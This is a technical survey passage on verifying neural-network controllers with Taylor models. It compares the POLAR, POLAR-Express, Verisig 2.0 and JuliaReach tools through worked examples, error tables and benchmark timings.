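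The second is the Bernstein polynomial, which only requires the function to be continuous. For an activation function $\sigma$ on $[a, b]$, the order-$k$ Bernstein polynomial is

$$p(z) = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \sigma\!\left(a + \tfrac{s}{k}(b-a)\right)\binom{k}{s}\left(\frac{z-a}{b-a}\right)^{s}\left(\frac{b-z}{b-a}\right)^{k-s}.$$

The Bernstein polynomial is a weighted average of the function's values at $k+1$ evenly spaced points, with the weights shifting from the left end to the right end as $z$ increases. Huang and colleagues write that it agrees with the function at all $k+1$ points, but in general it does so only at the two ends, because averaging smooths out the function's bends in between.

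For $\tanh$, whether a Bernstein polynomial is more accurate than a Taylor polynomial of the same order depends on the interval. Huang and colleagues also claimed in an early draft that Bernstein polynomials are always more accurate. The table compares the largest errors of the two.

| Order | Taylor, $[-0.5, 0.5]$ | Bernstein, $[-0.5, 0.5]$ | Taylor, $[-2, 2]$ | Bernstein, $[-2, 2]$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
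| 1 | 0.038 | 0.014 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.011 | 1.63 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.00038 | 0.0073 | 2.64 | 0.16 |
| 7 | 0.000039 | 0.0055 | 4.27 | 0.13 |

On the narrow interval, the Taylor polynomial is more accurate from order 3 on, and at order 7 its error is about 140 times smaller. On the wide interval, the Taylor error grows with the order, while the Bernstein error falls slowly. Bernstein polynomials are therefore mainly useful when a neuron's input has a wide range, which happens when the initial set is large or the remainders have already grown. In tests on a quadrotor, POLAR used them for fewer than one in ten activation functions.

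POLAR bounds the Bernstein error by sampling. It divides the interval into $m$ equal segments and measures the difference between polynomial and function at the centre of each. Between a centre and the edge of its segment, neither curve can change by more than the function's steepest slope $L$ times half the segment's length, because a Bernstein polynomial is never steeper than the function it approximates. The bound is therefore

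$$\varepsilon = \max_{\text{centres}} |p - \sigma| + L\,\frac{b-a}{m},$$

and the remainder is $[-\varepsilon, \varepsilon]$. With 100 segments on $[-2, 2]$, the second term adds 0.04 for $\tanh$. This slack is another reason why the Taylor version often wins on narrow intervals.

Another problem with Bernstein polynomials is that truncating one may leave a large remainder, as Huang and colleagues point out in the draft. Cutting the high-degree terms from a Taylor polynomial leaves the Taylor polynomial of lower order, but a Bernstein polynomial has different coefficients at every order. POLAR has separate settings for the order of the activation polynomial and the order of the Taylor models. An example in a later tool summary by Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), also titled *POLAR-Express*, uses order 4 for the activation polynomial and order 6 for the Taylor models.

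### ReLU and its kink

The activation function ReLU returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. Its kink at 0 rules out a Taylor polynomial on any interval that contains 0 in its interior, so POLAR uses a Bernstein polynomial there. For $[-1, 1]$, the order-2 polynomial is

$$p(x) = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25x^2.$$

At 0, $p$ is 0.25 and ReLU is 0, and this difference is the largest error on the interval. The general sampling method would place a symmetric remainder around $p$ and widen it to cover the gaps between samples, which gives $\pm 0.265$ with 100 segments.

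In POLAR-Express, Wang and colleagues replaced sampling with an exact bound. Because ReLU is convex, its Bernstein polynomial never lies below it. The slope of the polynomial is always between 0 and 1, so the gap between the two curves grows up to the kink and shrinks after it. The gap is therefore largest at 0, where it equals $p(0)$. Moving the polynomial down by half of this gives the tightest remainder for its shape:

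$$\left(p(x) - \frac{p(0)}{2},\; \left[-\frac{p(0)}{2},\, \frac{p(0)}{2}\right]\right).$$

| Order | Remainder on $[-1, 1]$ |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\pm 0.25$ |
| 2 | $\pm 0.125$ |
| 3 | $\pm 0.125$ |
| 4 | $\pm 0.094$ |
| 6 | $\pm 0.078$ |
| 16 | $\pm 0.049$ |

At order 2, the new method halves the remainder and needs no samples. The remainder at order $k$ is roughly $0.2/\sqrt{k}$, so halving it takes about four times the order. Going from order 2 to order 3 changes nothing on this interval.

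Truncation can also cancel the gain from a higher order. At order 4, the polynomial is $0.1875 + 0.5x + 0.375x^2 - 0.0625x^4$ and the remainder has width 0.1875. If a tool then keeps only terms up to degree 2, removing the last term adds $[-0.0625, 0]$ to the remainder. Its width becomes 0.25, the same as at order 2.

Narrowing the interval reduces the remainder more effectively than raising the order, because the remainder scales with the interval's width. On $[-0.1, 0.1]$, order 2 gives $\pm 0.0125$. The remainder also depends on the position of the kink. The interval $[-0.1, 1.9]$ is as wide as $[-1, 1]$, but its order-2 remainder is only about $\pm 0.045$, since most of the interval lies on one side of the kink.

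If the whole interval lies on one side of 0, ReLU is linear there, and POLAR-Express returns either the input or 0 with no approximation error. The sampling formula would still add $L(b-a)/m$ for positive inputs, even though the polynomial matches ReLU exactly. With small initial sets, many neurons may never switch between the two linear pieces, and the network then acts on the state much like a fixed matrix.

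Wang and colleagues ran POLAR and POLAR-Express with the same settings on a ReLU controller for a three-variable plant. POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds, compared with 7.1 seconds for POLAR, and produced tighter enclosures.

Other polynomials have smaller errors than Bernstein's. For example, $0.0625 + 0.5x + 0.5x^2$ has as many terms as the order-2 Bernstein polynomial above, but stays within $\pm 0.0625$ of ReLU on $[-1, 1]$, which is half the error. However, its slope reaches 1.5 at the right end, while the Bernstein polynomial's slope never exceeds 1, and a steeper polynomial amplifies the remainder that the neuron's input already has. Once this remainder exceeds about $\pm 0.13$, the Bernstein polynomial gives the tighter bound on the neuron's output.

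### Choosing after composition

Huang and colleagues demonstrate the same effect on the sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-x})$. They compare two order-3 approximations:

$$p_1 = 0.5 + 0.25x - 0.02083x^3, \qquad p_2 = 0.5 + 0.24855x - 0.004583x^3.$$

Huang and colleagues compare two polynomial approximations on the input Taylor model $0.1y - 0.1y^2 + [-0.1, 0.1]$, with $y \in [-1, 1]$. The Taylor polynomial around 0 has remainder $[-0.00008, 0.00019]$, and the Bernstein polynomial on $[-0.3, 0.3]$ has remainder $\pm 0.00024$. They report that the Taylor polynomial, although more accurate, gives the output a remainder of $[-0.0466, 0.0477]$, which is wider than the $\pm 0.0253$ from the Bernstein polynomial.

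The first of these intervals appears to be too wide. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 0.25, so an error of $\pm 0.1$ in the input changes the output by at most $\pm 0.025$, and the other errors in this example are tiny. Applying the product rule for Taylor models step by step gives the following contributions.

| Source of the error | Taylor, $p_1$ | Bernstein, $p_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Linear term times the input's remainder | $\pm 0.0250$ | $\pm 0.0249$ |
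| Cubic term, including truncation | $[-0.0004, 0.0005]$ | $\pm 0.0001$ |
| Approximation error | $[-0.0001, 0.0002]$ | $\pm 0.0002$ |
| Total | $[-0.0255, 0.0257]$ | $\pm 0.0252$ |

Evaluating $p_1$ in Horner form gives the same total. The Bernstein version is therefore still tighter, but by less than 2 percent, whereas the printed figures suggest that its remainder is about half as wide.

The result depends on the input's large remainder, which is hundreds of times wider than either approximation error. The slightly smaller linear coefficient of $p_2$ therefore reduces the width by more than its larger error adds. If the input's remainder were $\pm 0.001$, the Taylor version would instead be narrower, by about 4 percent.

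The stated errors also make the Taylor polynomial look less accurate than it is. On $[-0.3, 0.3]$, its error is at most about 0.000005, nearly forty times smaller than its remainder bound, while the Bernstein polynomial's error reaches 0.00017. A sharper bound on the Taylor error would favour $p_1$ more often, though not in this example, where the linear and cubic terms alone are enough for it to lose the comparison.

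Since neither approximation is always better, POLAR computes both for each smooth activation function, substitutes the input into both, and keeps the output with the smaller remainder. This can double the number of polynomial multiplications, but a smaller remainder narrows the input intervals of the next layer, which helps every later approximation.

In the early draft, POLAR used Bernstein polynomials for all activation functions. It failed to verify one sigmoid controller with two state variables, which Verisig 2.0 did verify. Huang and colleagues attributed the failure mainly to combining Bernstein approximations with truncation. The published version, which chooses between Bernstein and Taylor approximations, verified the controller in nine seconds. This result fits their explanation, though other changes may have contributed.

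### Symbolic remainders across layers

So far, each layer turns its errors into plain intervals, and the next layer treats these intervals as independent. Suppose an input with error $r \in [-0.01, 0.01]$ feeds two neurons with weight 1, both neurons have slope 1, and the next layer subtracts one output from the other. The errors cancel, but interval arithmetic gives $\pm 0.02$.

This can inflate errors considerably in wide layers. Suppose an error reaches 64 neurons with equal strength, and the next layer adds their outputs with weights of equal size but random sign. With intervals, the error in the sum is 64 times one neuron's contribution. The true error is typically about six times that contribution, because most of the positive and negative parts cancel. Trained weights are not random, but they usually have mixed signs too.

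POLAR therefore stores remainders symbolically, as the queue method for plants does, with network layers in place of time steps. Huang and colleagues split each activation polynomial into its linear terms and the rest. Let $W_i$ and $B_i$ be the weights and biases of layer $i$, let $Q_i$ be the matrix of linear coefficients of its activation polynomials, and let $N_i$ be their constant and nonlinear terms. If the layer receives the Taylor model $p + R$ and the approximation error is $I_{\sigma,i}$, its output is

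$$Q_iW_i\,p + Q_iW_i\,R + \big[\,Q_iB_i + N_i(W_i(p + R) + B_i) + I_{\sigma,i}\,\big].$$

The matrix $Q_i$ is diagonal, because each activation function acts on only one neuron's input. The tool evaluates the bracket as a polynomial plus a new error interval $J_i$, and stores the matrix $\Phi_i = Q_iW_i$ instead of boxing $Q_iW_iR$. After layer $i$, the remainder is

$$J_i + \Phi_i J_{i-1} + \Phi_i\Phi_{i-1}J_{i-2} + \cdots + \Phi_i\cdots\Phi_2 J_1 + \Phi_i\cdots\Phi_1 I_1,$$

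where $I_1$ is the remainder of the state that enters the network. In the example with two neurons, the product of the matrices is $(1, -1)\binom{1}{1} = 0$, so the error disappears, as it should.

Multiplying the matrices together first can tighten the bounds, because entries with opposite signs can cancel. This helps with a new error $J_i$ only if it passes through at least two more layers. Applying a single matrix to a box gives the same interval bounds either way, since the neurons' own approximation errors are treated as independent. A network with a single hidden layer can therefore benefit only in the term for $I_1$, the error of the incoming state.

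As with plants, only the linear part avoids boxing, so the method works best when each neuron's input has a narrow range. Writing the activation polynomial in powers of the distance from the middle of this range also helps, because the linear coefficient is then the slope at that midpoint and the nonlinear terms have little effect on small errors.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the combined effect in their draft with a sigmoid network that has two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and one output. The Taylor models have order 2. With Taylor polynomials alone, the remainders reach about $10^{23}$ in the first hidden layer, even though a sigmoid's output always lies between 0 and 1. With Bernstein polynomials, the remainder of the final output is $\pm 0.132$, and adding symbolic remainders reduces it to $\pm 0.069$.

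Even the better result preserves little of the dependence on the initial state, so as a command in a real control loop it would be little more useful than an interval. The non-constant terms of its polynomial add up to at most about 0.012, a sixth of the remainder's half-width. The network's inputs in this example have wide ranges and start with remainders of $\pm 0.1$, so the first layer already introduces large errors.

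### What the matrices cost

At layer $i$, POLAR multiplies each of the $i-1$ stored matrices by $\Phi_i$. For a network with $M$ hidden layers and an output layer, this takes $M(M+1)/2$ matrix products, which is six for three hidden layers and 55 for ten. The number of products therefore grows quadratically with depth. POLAR does not need a maximum queue length here, because a controller has far fewer layers than a run has time steps.

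For a controller with 12 inputs, three hidden layers of 64 neurons and three outputs, the six matrix products for symbolic remainders take about 390,000 scalar multiplications, more than two thirds of them in the product of two $64 \times 64$ matrices. Multiplying two full order-4 polynomials in 12 variables takes 3.3 million coefficient products, and each hidden layer can require 192 such multiplications. Symbolic remainders therefore add almost nothing to this network's total computation, and the narrower intervals they produce can shorten a run.

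Very wide layers would change this balance for a plant with only a few state variables, because multiplying two $w \times w$ matrices takes $w^3$ operations, or a billion for 1,000 neurons per layer. If the activation polynomials had 1,820 terms each, they would still take more work than the matrix products at that width.

### One interval at the output

After the last layer, POLAR evaluates all the stored products and adds the results, which turns the symbolic remainder into a single interval $I_r$. The command is then an ordinary Taylor model that the plant analysis can use.

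This final step discards the connection between the state's error and the command's error, so the remainder in the cubic example grows by a factor of 1.5 per control step while the actual error halves. The product $\Phi_{M+1}\cdots\Phi_1$ describes, to first order, how an error in the state changes the command. For the cubic controller, this product is about $-1$, and keeping it for one more multiplication would restore the factor of 0.5.

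Shorter control steps reduce the effect per step but do not remove it. If the controller removes 5 percent of any deviation in each step, an actual error shrinks to about 8 percent of its original size over 50 steps, while a remainder that grows by 5 percent per step becomes 11.5 times as large.

Huang et al. and Wang et al. both use symbolic remainders only inside the network. Neither paper specifies whether the plant's own queue continues from one control step to the next. A queue that did continue would prevent repeated boxing under the plant's dynamics, but it would not restore the lost cancellation while the network's output has a plain interval as its remainder, because the plant analysis would treat that interval as a new, unrelated error at each control step.

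The papers also do not state the cutoff threshold used in their experiments. POLAR uses the Taylor model library of Flow\*, which sweeps small terms after each multiplication, so the number of terms in practice depends on the threshold as well as the order. There are at most $\binom{n+k}{k}$ terms whatever the threshold, but the published running times do not show how much of the speed comes from sweeping.

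### What POLAR-Express changed

Besides the new treatment of ReLU, POLAR-Express computes the neurons of a layer in parallel, which is straightforward because each neuron's Taylor model depends only on the previous layer. Wang and colleagues measured the time for the network and the plant separately, with one thread and with twelve.

| Controller | Network, 1 thread | Network, 12 threads | Plant, 1 thread |
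|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables, ReLU, 2 × 20 neurons | 0.09 s | 0.54 s | 0.08 s |
| 6 variables, tanh, 3 × 20 neurons | 4.4 s | 2.6 s | 0.14 s |
| Spacecraft docking, tanh, 2 × 64 neurons | 25.5 s | 15.8 s | 29.8 s |
| Quadrotor, 12 variables, sigmoid, 3 × 64 neurons | 809 s | 317 s | 198 s |

For the quadrotor, analyzing the network takes 80 percent of the single-threaded running time. Twelve threads make this part about 2.6 times as fast, but the whole run only 1.9 times as fast, because the plant analysis does not use the extra threads. For the smallest controller, starting and coordinating the threads takes longer than the calculation. The single-threaded version is identical to POLAR when there are no ReLU neurons, so the other three single-threaded times also apply to POLAR.

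Controllers often transform measurements before they reach the network and the network's output before it reaches the plant. POLAR-Express includes both transformations in its calculation. In the docking problem, a spacecraft must approach a target without exceeding a speed limit that decreases as it gets closer. The plant has five variables, but the network has six inputs, including the total speed $\sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2}$. The extra input is another Taylor model in the same variables, so it does not make the polynomials larger.

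These stages can also contain conditions, such as limiting a command to what a motor can deliver. POLAR-Express must then restrict a Taylor model to the states that meet the condition. The restricted set is generally not a Taylor model, so the tool encloses it in one by narrowing the domain of the variables. It can therefore handle a quadrotor controller that selects from a fixed list of commands.

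Yang and colleagues later used POLAR-Express while a small wheeled robot was driving. A neural network steered the robot around obstacles, and POLAR-Express repeatedly computed an enclosure of the positions the robot could reach over the next 30 control steps. If the enclosure overlapped with an obstacle, a backup controller took over until the network's predicted path was clear again. In this role, an enclosure that is too wide triggers the backup controller unnecessarily but does not make the robot unsafe.

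High-dimensional plants remain difficult. Wang and colleagues say the main obstacles are the number of state variables, the length of a control step and the number of control steps, rather than the size of the network. This fits the method, since a larger network adds Taylor models, while each additional state variable makes every model larger. The later summary suggests splitting the plant into smaller systems or exploiting the structure of particular networks.

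A different approach is to derive bounds for the network as a whole. In *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) observe that existing methods for smooth networks use at most second-order information, and they develop higher-order bounds on a network's outputs over a given set of inputs. To use such bounds in a control loop, a tool would still have to express them in the variables of the initial set, or it would lose the cancellation between the state and the command.

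## How Verisig 2.0 rotates and restarts the polynomial

Verisig 2.0 changes the polynomials themselves, whereas POLAR leaves them as they are and stores errors beside them. In each layer, Verisig 2.0 rotates the polynomials to compute interval bounds along better axes. When the remainders of the plant's state grow too large, it discards the polynomials and starts again from a box. This restart leaves each state variable with only two terms, so it removes more terms than any degree limit or cutoff threshold.

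### From differential equations to Taylor polynomials

The first Verisig left the network to Flow\*. Ivanov and colleagues used the fact that the slope of the sigmoid depends only on its value, $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$. For a neuron with input $x$, the function $g(t) = \sigma(tx)$ therefore satisfies

$$\dot g = x\,g\,(1-g), \qquad g(0) = 0.5,$$

and reaches $\sigma(x)$ at $t = 1$. Flow\* can integrate this equation as if it described a plant, over one unit of artificial time per layer, while the real plant stands still.

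A layer of $N$ neurons needs $2N$ extra state variables, one for each neuron's input and one for its output. The local expansions stay small because each neuron's equation contains only its own two variables. But the integration takes a long time, and every time step adds its own error. One test was the mountain car, an underpowered car that has to reverse up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. With two hidden layers of only 16 neurons, Verisig took 465 to 1,424 seconds on each of 12 small pieces of the starting interval.

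Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, dropped the integration and replaced each sigmoid or tanh with a Taylor polynomial and an error bound, as POLAR later did. In one of their examples, a sigmoid neuron's input stays within 0.0914 of 0.1854, where an order-2 polynomial is off by at most about 0.000016. Representing an activation function now takes a few coefficients and one interval, and raising the order directly reduces the error.

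Most pieces of the mountain car problem took about half a minute with this version. An adaptive cruise control problem, in which one car follows another, took roughly 25 minutes per piece instead of more than nine hours. The remainder of the network's output was also much smaller than in the first version, but it still grew from layer to layer. Verisig 2.0 was meant to slow this growth.

### Rotating the neuron inputs

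Suppose two neurons have the inputs $y_1 = a + 0.1b$ and $y_2 = a - 0.1b$, with $a, b \in [-1, 1]$. The pairs $(y_1, y_2)$ fill a thin strip along the diagonal with an area of 0.8. The smallest axis-aligned box around the strip has an area of 4.84, six times as much, while a box turned by 45° fits exactly.

Preconditioning looks for such a turned box. Ivanov and colleagues adapted it from the analysis of differential equations and apply it in every layer.

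1. Write the vector of neuron inputs as $c + Az + N(z) + I$, where $c$ holds the constants, $A$ the linear coefficients and $N$ the terms of higher degree.
2. Factor the matrix as $A = QR$. The columns of $Q$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other, and $R$ is zero below the diagonal.
3. Split the Taylor model into a left factor $c + Qs$ and a right factor $s = Rz + Q^{\top}N(z) + Q^{\top}I$.
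4. Apply the activation functions to the left factor only.
5. Substitute the right factor for $s$, which gives a Taylor model in $z$ again.

The linear terms determine the axes because they usually dominate once every variable ranges over $[-1, 1]$. These axes can be a poor choice if a quadratic coefficient is larger than the linear ones.

For the strip, $Q$ is a turn by 45° combined with a reflection, and $R$ is diagonal with entries 1.414 and 0.141. Now let $y_1$ also contain the term $0.05a^2$, and let both inputs have the remainder $\pm 0.01$. The right factor is then

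$$s_1 = 1.414a + 0.035a^2 \pm 0.014, \qquad s_2 = 0.141b + 0.035a^2 \pm 0.014,$$

and the left factor is $y_1 = 0.707(s_1 + s_2)$, $y_2 = 0.707(s_1 - s_2)$. The left factor has no remainder and no curvature, so the activation polynomials start from something very simple.

It is hard to tell how much this helps inside a network. If a neuron's input is linear in $z$, interval arithmetic already bounds it exactly, so a rotation cannot narrow that interval. Ivanov and colleagues expect the gain to come from not enclosing all the inputs together in a box, but they did not test preconditioning without shrink wrapping.

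### Putting the factors back together

Solvers for differential equations can keep the two factors separate. As Neher and colleagues describe, the integration continues with only the left factor. Each time step then starts from a short linear polynomial, which saves a lot of polynomial arithmetic.

Verisig 2.0 composes the factors again after every layer. If it kept them separate, most of the variation over the initial set would stay in the rightmost factor. The next layer's QR factorization would then apply only to the remaining variation, and Ivanov and colleagues write that the benefit would decrease after the first layer.

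Composing also keeps the number of variables down. A layer of 20 neurons over a two-dimensional initial set has a matrix $A$ with 20 rows and two columns. The split is exact for any $N$ only if $Q$ is square, in which case $s$ has 20 components. An order-2 polynomial in 20 variables can have 231 terms, compared with six in the two variables of the initial set.

Rotating and restarting requires one substitution of polynomials per layer and widens the remainder. In the example, substituting $s_1$ and $s_2$ back without any activation function in between returns the polynomials $a + 0.1b + 0.05a^2$ and $a - 0.1b$ unchanged, but the remainders grow from $\pm 0.01$ to $\pm 0.02$. This happens because the tool boxes the error twice, once along the rotated axes and once along the original ones. For $w$ neurons, boxing twice can widen the remainder by a factor of up to $w$. Symbolic remainders avoid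 this repeated boxing.

### Absorbing the remainder

Preconditioning changes the axes along which a tool measures the remainder, but the remainder stays an interval. Shrink wrapping, which Berz and Makino developed for differential equations, enlarges the polynomial slightly so that it covers the remainder, then sets the remainder to zero.

Surprisingly, a larger set can lead to a tighter result. *Shrink wrapping for Taylor models revisited* (Bünger, 2017) gives a small example. When the Taylor model $x \pm 0.1$, with $x \in [-1, 1]$, is multiplied by itself, the product rule gives $x^2 \pm 0.21$, which ranges from $-0.21$ to $1.21$. If the tool first replaces the model by $1.1x$, which has the same range, the square is $1.21x^2$, which ranges from $0$ to $1.21$. This range is tighter because the polynomial preserves the fact that both factors are the same number, while the interval does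 not. Beyond such examples the evidence is mostly numerical, and Bünger points out that nobody has published a complete error analysis.

The classical procedure has four steps. Neher and colleagues demonstrate it on

$$U = 2 + 4a + \tfrac12 a^2 \pm 0.2, \qquad V = 1 + 3b + ab \pm 0.1.$$

1. Remove the constants 2 and 1.
2. Multiply by the inverse of the linear part. This leaves $a + \tfrac18 a^2 \pm 0.05$ and $b + \tfrac13 ab \pm 0.034$.
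3. Find a bound $s$ on the nonlinear terms, a bound $t$ on their partial derivatives and a bound $d$ on the remainders. Here $s = t = \tfrac13$ and $d = 0.05$. For two variables, the shrink wrap factor is
$$q = 1 + \frac{d}{(1-t)(1-s)} = \frac{89}{80}.$$
4. Multiply the original polynomials, without their constants, by $q$ and add the constants again.

The resulting polynomials are $2 + 4.45a + 0.556a^2$ and $1 + 3.3375b + 1.1125ab$, with no remainder. (The preprint gives the coefficient of $b$ as 287/80, but three times 89/80 is 267/80.) Classical shrink wrapping keeps every term, so it does not reduce the size of the polynomials.

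### A gap in the proof

Bünger found that multiplying the polynomial by $q$ does not always cover the old set, contrary to Berz and Makino's theorem. One counterexample is the map with components $x_1$ and $x_2 + 0.24x_1^2 - 0.99$, for which the formula gives $q = 2$ with $d = 0.0052$. At $x_1 = x_2 = 1$, the map's value is $(1, 0.25)$. For twice the map to reach that point, $x_1$ must be 0.5 and $x_2$ must then be 1.055, which lies outside the domain. Berz and Makino had assumed in their proof that scaling up a set moves its boundary outward along every axis, which is true for a box around zero but not for every curved set.

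That example has a large constant term, which tools remove beforehand. But in a second counterexample, the only nonlinear terms are quadratic and their coefficients can be arbitrarily small, so the theorem would still be false under stricter limits on the curvature.

In the corrected version, Bünger stretches the domain instead of the result. The tool multiplies each variable $z_i$ by its own factor $q_i$ before evaluating the polynomial. The factors must satisfy a condition on the derivatives over the stretched domain. For the example above, the smallest factors that satisfy it are about 1.068 for $a$ and 1.090 for $b$.

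| Component | Width before | Classical, factor 89/80 | Stretched domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $U$ | 8.40 | 8.90 | 8.55 |
| $V$ | 8.20 | 8.90 | 8.87 |

So the corrected method is also tighter here, mainly because $a$ no longer has to use the factor that $b$ needs.

### Restarting from a box

Verisig 2.0 does not depend on either theorem. Ivanov and colleagues found in initial experiments that a much simpler replacement lost no precision. For each state variable, the tool computes an interval $[a_i, b_i]$ that contains the whole Taylor model, including its remainder, and replaces the model by

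$$x_i = \frac{a_i + b_i}{2} + \frac{b_i - a_i}{2}\, z_i, \qquad z_i \in [-1, 1],$$

with a fresh variable $z_i$ and no remainder. This is always a valid enclosure, because it is simply the bounding box of the current states.

With 12 state variables at order 4, a restart reduces each polynomial from up to 1,820 terms to two, and the whole state from up to 21,840 coefficients to 24. The network computes its command from all the variables, which mixes them again, so the polynomials can become dense again within a control step or two. The new variables also describe the state at the restart instead of the initial state, so the final enclosure no longer shows which starting states lead to which end states.

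The tool restarts the polynomial when a remainder exceeds both $10^{-6}$ and 1 percent of the Taylor model's total range. Restarting more often would lose useful dependence information for little gain.

With a single state variable, a restart loses almost no precision. In the cubic example from the section on term growth, the order-3 remainder is only 0.5 percent of the range after two control steps, so the tool does not restart. After the third step the remainder reaches 1.7 percent, and the tool restarts with $x_3 = 0.0705z$, slightly wider than the true range of $\pm 0.0698$. The error is then part of the polynomial, and the controller's command cancels against it. The excess of 0.0007 therefore halves at each step along with the state, instead of growing by 50 percent as the remainder would. POLAR's symbolic remainders do not shrink the error in this way.

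### Lost correlations

With more than one state variable, the box discards the dependence between them. Let $x_1 = a$ and $x_2 = 0.9a$ with $a \in [-1, 1]$, each with remainder $\pm 0.02$. The difference $x_1 - x_2$ is $0.1a \pm 0.04$, so it lies within $\pm 0.14$. After a restart, $x_1 = 1.02z_1$ and $x_2 = 0.92z_2$ vary independently, and the difference can reach $\pm 1.94$, almost fourteen times as much. Each variable's range is unchanged, so a plot of a single variable would not show that the dependence was lost. The bounds widen as soon as the plant or the network subtracts one variable from the other.

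Rotating plants are also a bad case. For example, a square of half-width 0.05 that has turned by 45° ranges over $\pm 0.0707$ in both coordinates. If the remainder has just reached 1 percent of that range, the restart encloses the turned square in a box of twice its area. After another 45°, the true states are back within $\pm 0.05$, but the enclosure extends to $\pm 0.101$. Without the restart it would extend to about $\pm 0.051$. The restart has this effect because it boxes the whole set, whereas boxing the remainder alone widens only the remainder.

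Classical shrink wrapping preserves correlations, but it needs the inverse of the linear part. In the example with $x_2 = 0.9a$ there is no inverse, because both variables depend on $a$ alone. If $x_2$ also contained a small term $0.01b$, the inverse would exist, but it would magnify the remainder to $\pm 3.8$. The classical factor would then be 4.8, and $x_1$ would range over $\pm 4.8$. Neher and colleagues expect such breakdowns whenever a plant stretches or shrinks some directions faster than others, and a good controller often makes it do so. Bünger's version, which uses separate factors, would stretch $a$ by 1.02 and only $b$ by 4.8, and $x_1 - x_2$ would stay within $\pm 0.15$, as before. This works because the example is linear. In a nonlinear example, the condition on the derivatives may fail on a domain stretched that far.

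When the factors are not close to 1, Bünger suggests enclosing the set in a linear image of a box instead. If a tool takes the matrix for this image from a QR factorization, the result is a box with rotated axes. In the first example, one axis then points along $(1, 0.9)$, and the difference lies within $\pm 0.142$, nearly as tight as before the restart.

Another option is to keep the polynomial and give a fresh variable only to its remainder, as *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* does for planned commands. The table compares the three restarts and lists the number of terms for 12 state variables at order 4.

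| Restart | Bound on $x_1 - x_2$ | Terms per state variable afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\pm 0.14$ | up to 1,820 |
| Axis-aligned box | $\pm 1.94$ | 2 |
| Rotated box | $\pm 0.142$ | up to 13 |
| Fresh variable for the remainder only | $\pm 0.14$ | up to 1,821 |

The rotated box seems better when states are strongly correlated, since 13 terms take hardly more computation than two. The last method loses nothing at first, but it doubles the number of variables from 12 to 24, so later polynomials can have up to 20,475 terms.

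*Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* builds on Verisig and still restarts the plant's own state from an axis-aligned box, but it warns that the error of existing shrink wrapping methods increases dramatically in high dimensions. For its quadcopter, a box around all 14 state variables and planned commands would lose every dependency between the plan and the state it was made for, so the tool treats the state variables and the commands separately.

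### Ten benchmarks

Ivanov and colleagues tested Verisig 2.0 on ten benchmark systems with a total of 17 sigmoid and tanh controllers. It verified 16 of them, including both controllers for the small test case from the first section. The earlier Verisig verified 11. ReachNN\*, a later version of ReachNN, verified nine of the 13 it could handle. NNV, whose methods suit ReLU networks better, verified none.

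The table shows the running times for some of the controllers. The two versions of Verisig solve the same problem in each row.

| System and controller | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 variables (B3), tanh, 2 × 20 neurons | 43 s | 32 s | 98 s |
| 3 variables (B5), sigmoid, 3 × 100 | 196 s | 51 s | 1,063 s |
| Oscillator, 4 variables, tanh, 3 × 20 | 70 s | 43 s | 134 s |
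| Cruise control, tanh, 3 × 20 | 1,512 s | 529 s | unknown |
| Mountain car, sigmoid, 2 × 16 | 52 s | 48 s | 33 s |
| Mountain car, sigmoid, 2 × 200 | 4,311 s | 1,241 s | unknown |
| Quadrotor, 6 variables, tanh, 2 × 20 | 697 s | 636 s | 703 s |
| Racing car, tanh, 2 × 64 | 3,654 s | 3,411 s | 52,021 s |

The paper reports a speed-up of up to 21 times over Verisig. That figure comes from the second row and compares Verisig 2.0 on 40 cores with Verisig, which can use only one. On a single core, Verisig 2.0 is 5.4 times as fast in that row. Its largest single-core gain is on the racing car, where it is 14 times as fast. On the smaller mountain car controller, it is slower than Verisig because the network is so small that most of the time is spent analyzing the plant.

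The racing car's network takes as input 21 laser distances to the walls of a corridor. If the enclosure of the car's position is wide, one laser ray may hit either of two walls, and the tool must follow each case separately. A tighter enclosure leads to fewer cases, which probably explains much of the gain. Shorter polynomials after each restart should also save time, and Verisig 2.0's new data structures may contribute. The tests do not separate these effects.

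The results show that the method prevents some failures. On the cruise control problem, the earlier Verisig's enclosures became too wide to prove that the cars reach the goal region, while Verisig 2.0's stayed narrow enough. Ivanov and colleagues think preconditioning is especially useful there because the network has more inputs. On the small test case, ReachNN\*'s enclosures eventually started to grow quickly and Verisig 2.0's did not. The researchers attribute this difference to shrink wrapping.

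On the mountain car, Ivanov and colleagues also measured how widening the hidden layers from 16 to 200 neurons affects the growth of the remainder for the car's position. The remainder grows much faster with the wider network. It falls back to zero at each restart, but this does not mean that the enclosure is exact. They warn that the remainder alone can be misleading, because it also depends on the size and shape of the true reachable set.

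The wider network has 12.5 times as many neurons per layer, and the single-core running time increases 83-fold. The time spent on the network must have grown by an even larger factor, because the plant accounted for most of the original 52 seconds. The number of weights between the two hidden layers increases 156-fold, from 256 to 40,000, so computing the weighted sums may explain most of the extra time.

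None of the ten systems has more than six state variables, which suits a method whose restarts lose more precision as the number of variables grows.

### Renewing only the commands

JuliaReach restarts part of its Taylor model at every control step, whatever the size of the remainder. It has to, because it analyses the network with zonotopes. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* describes the conversion with the Taylor model

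$$p_1 = 1.7 - 0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 + 0.6z_1^2, \qquad p_2 = 1.2 + 0.3z_1 + 0.8z_2 + 0.6z_2^2.$$

The linear terms become part of the zonotope exactly. The tool encloses each quadratic term in $[0, 0.6]$, or $0.3 \pm 0.3$, and adds the 0.3 to the constant. Converting back gives

$$2.0 - 0.5z_1 + 0.4z_2 \pm 0.3, \qquad 1.5 + 0.3z_1 + 0.8z_2 \pm 0.3.$$

The round trip therefore has the same effect as a degree limit of 1. If the tool did this to the plant's state at every control step, it would lose all curvature each time, but a bounding box would lose much more.

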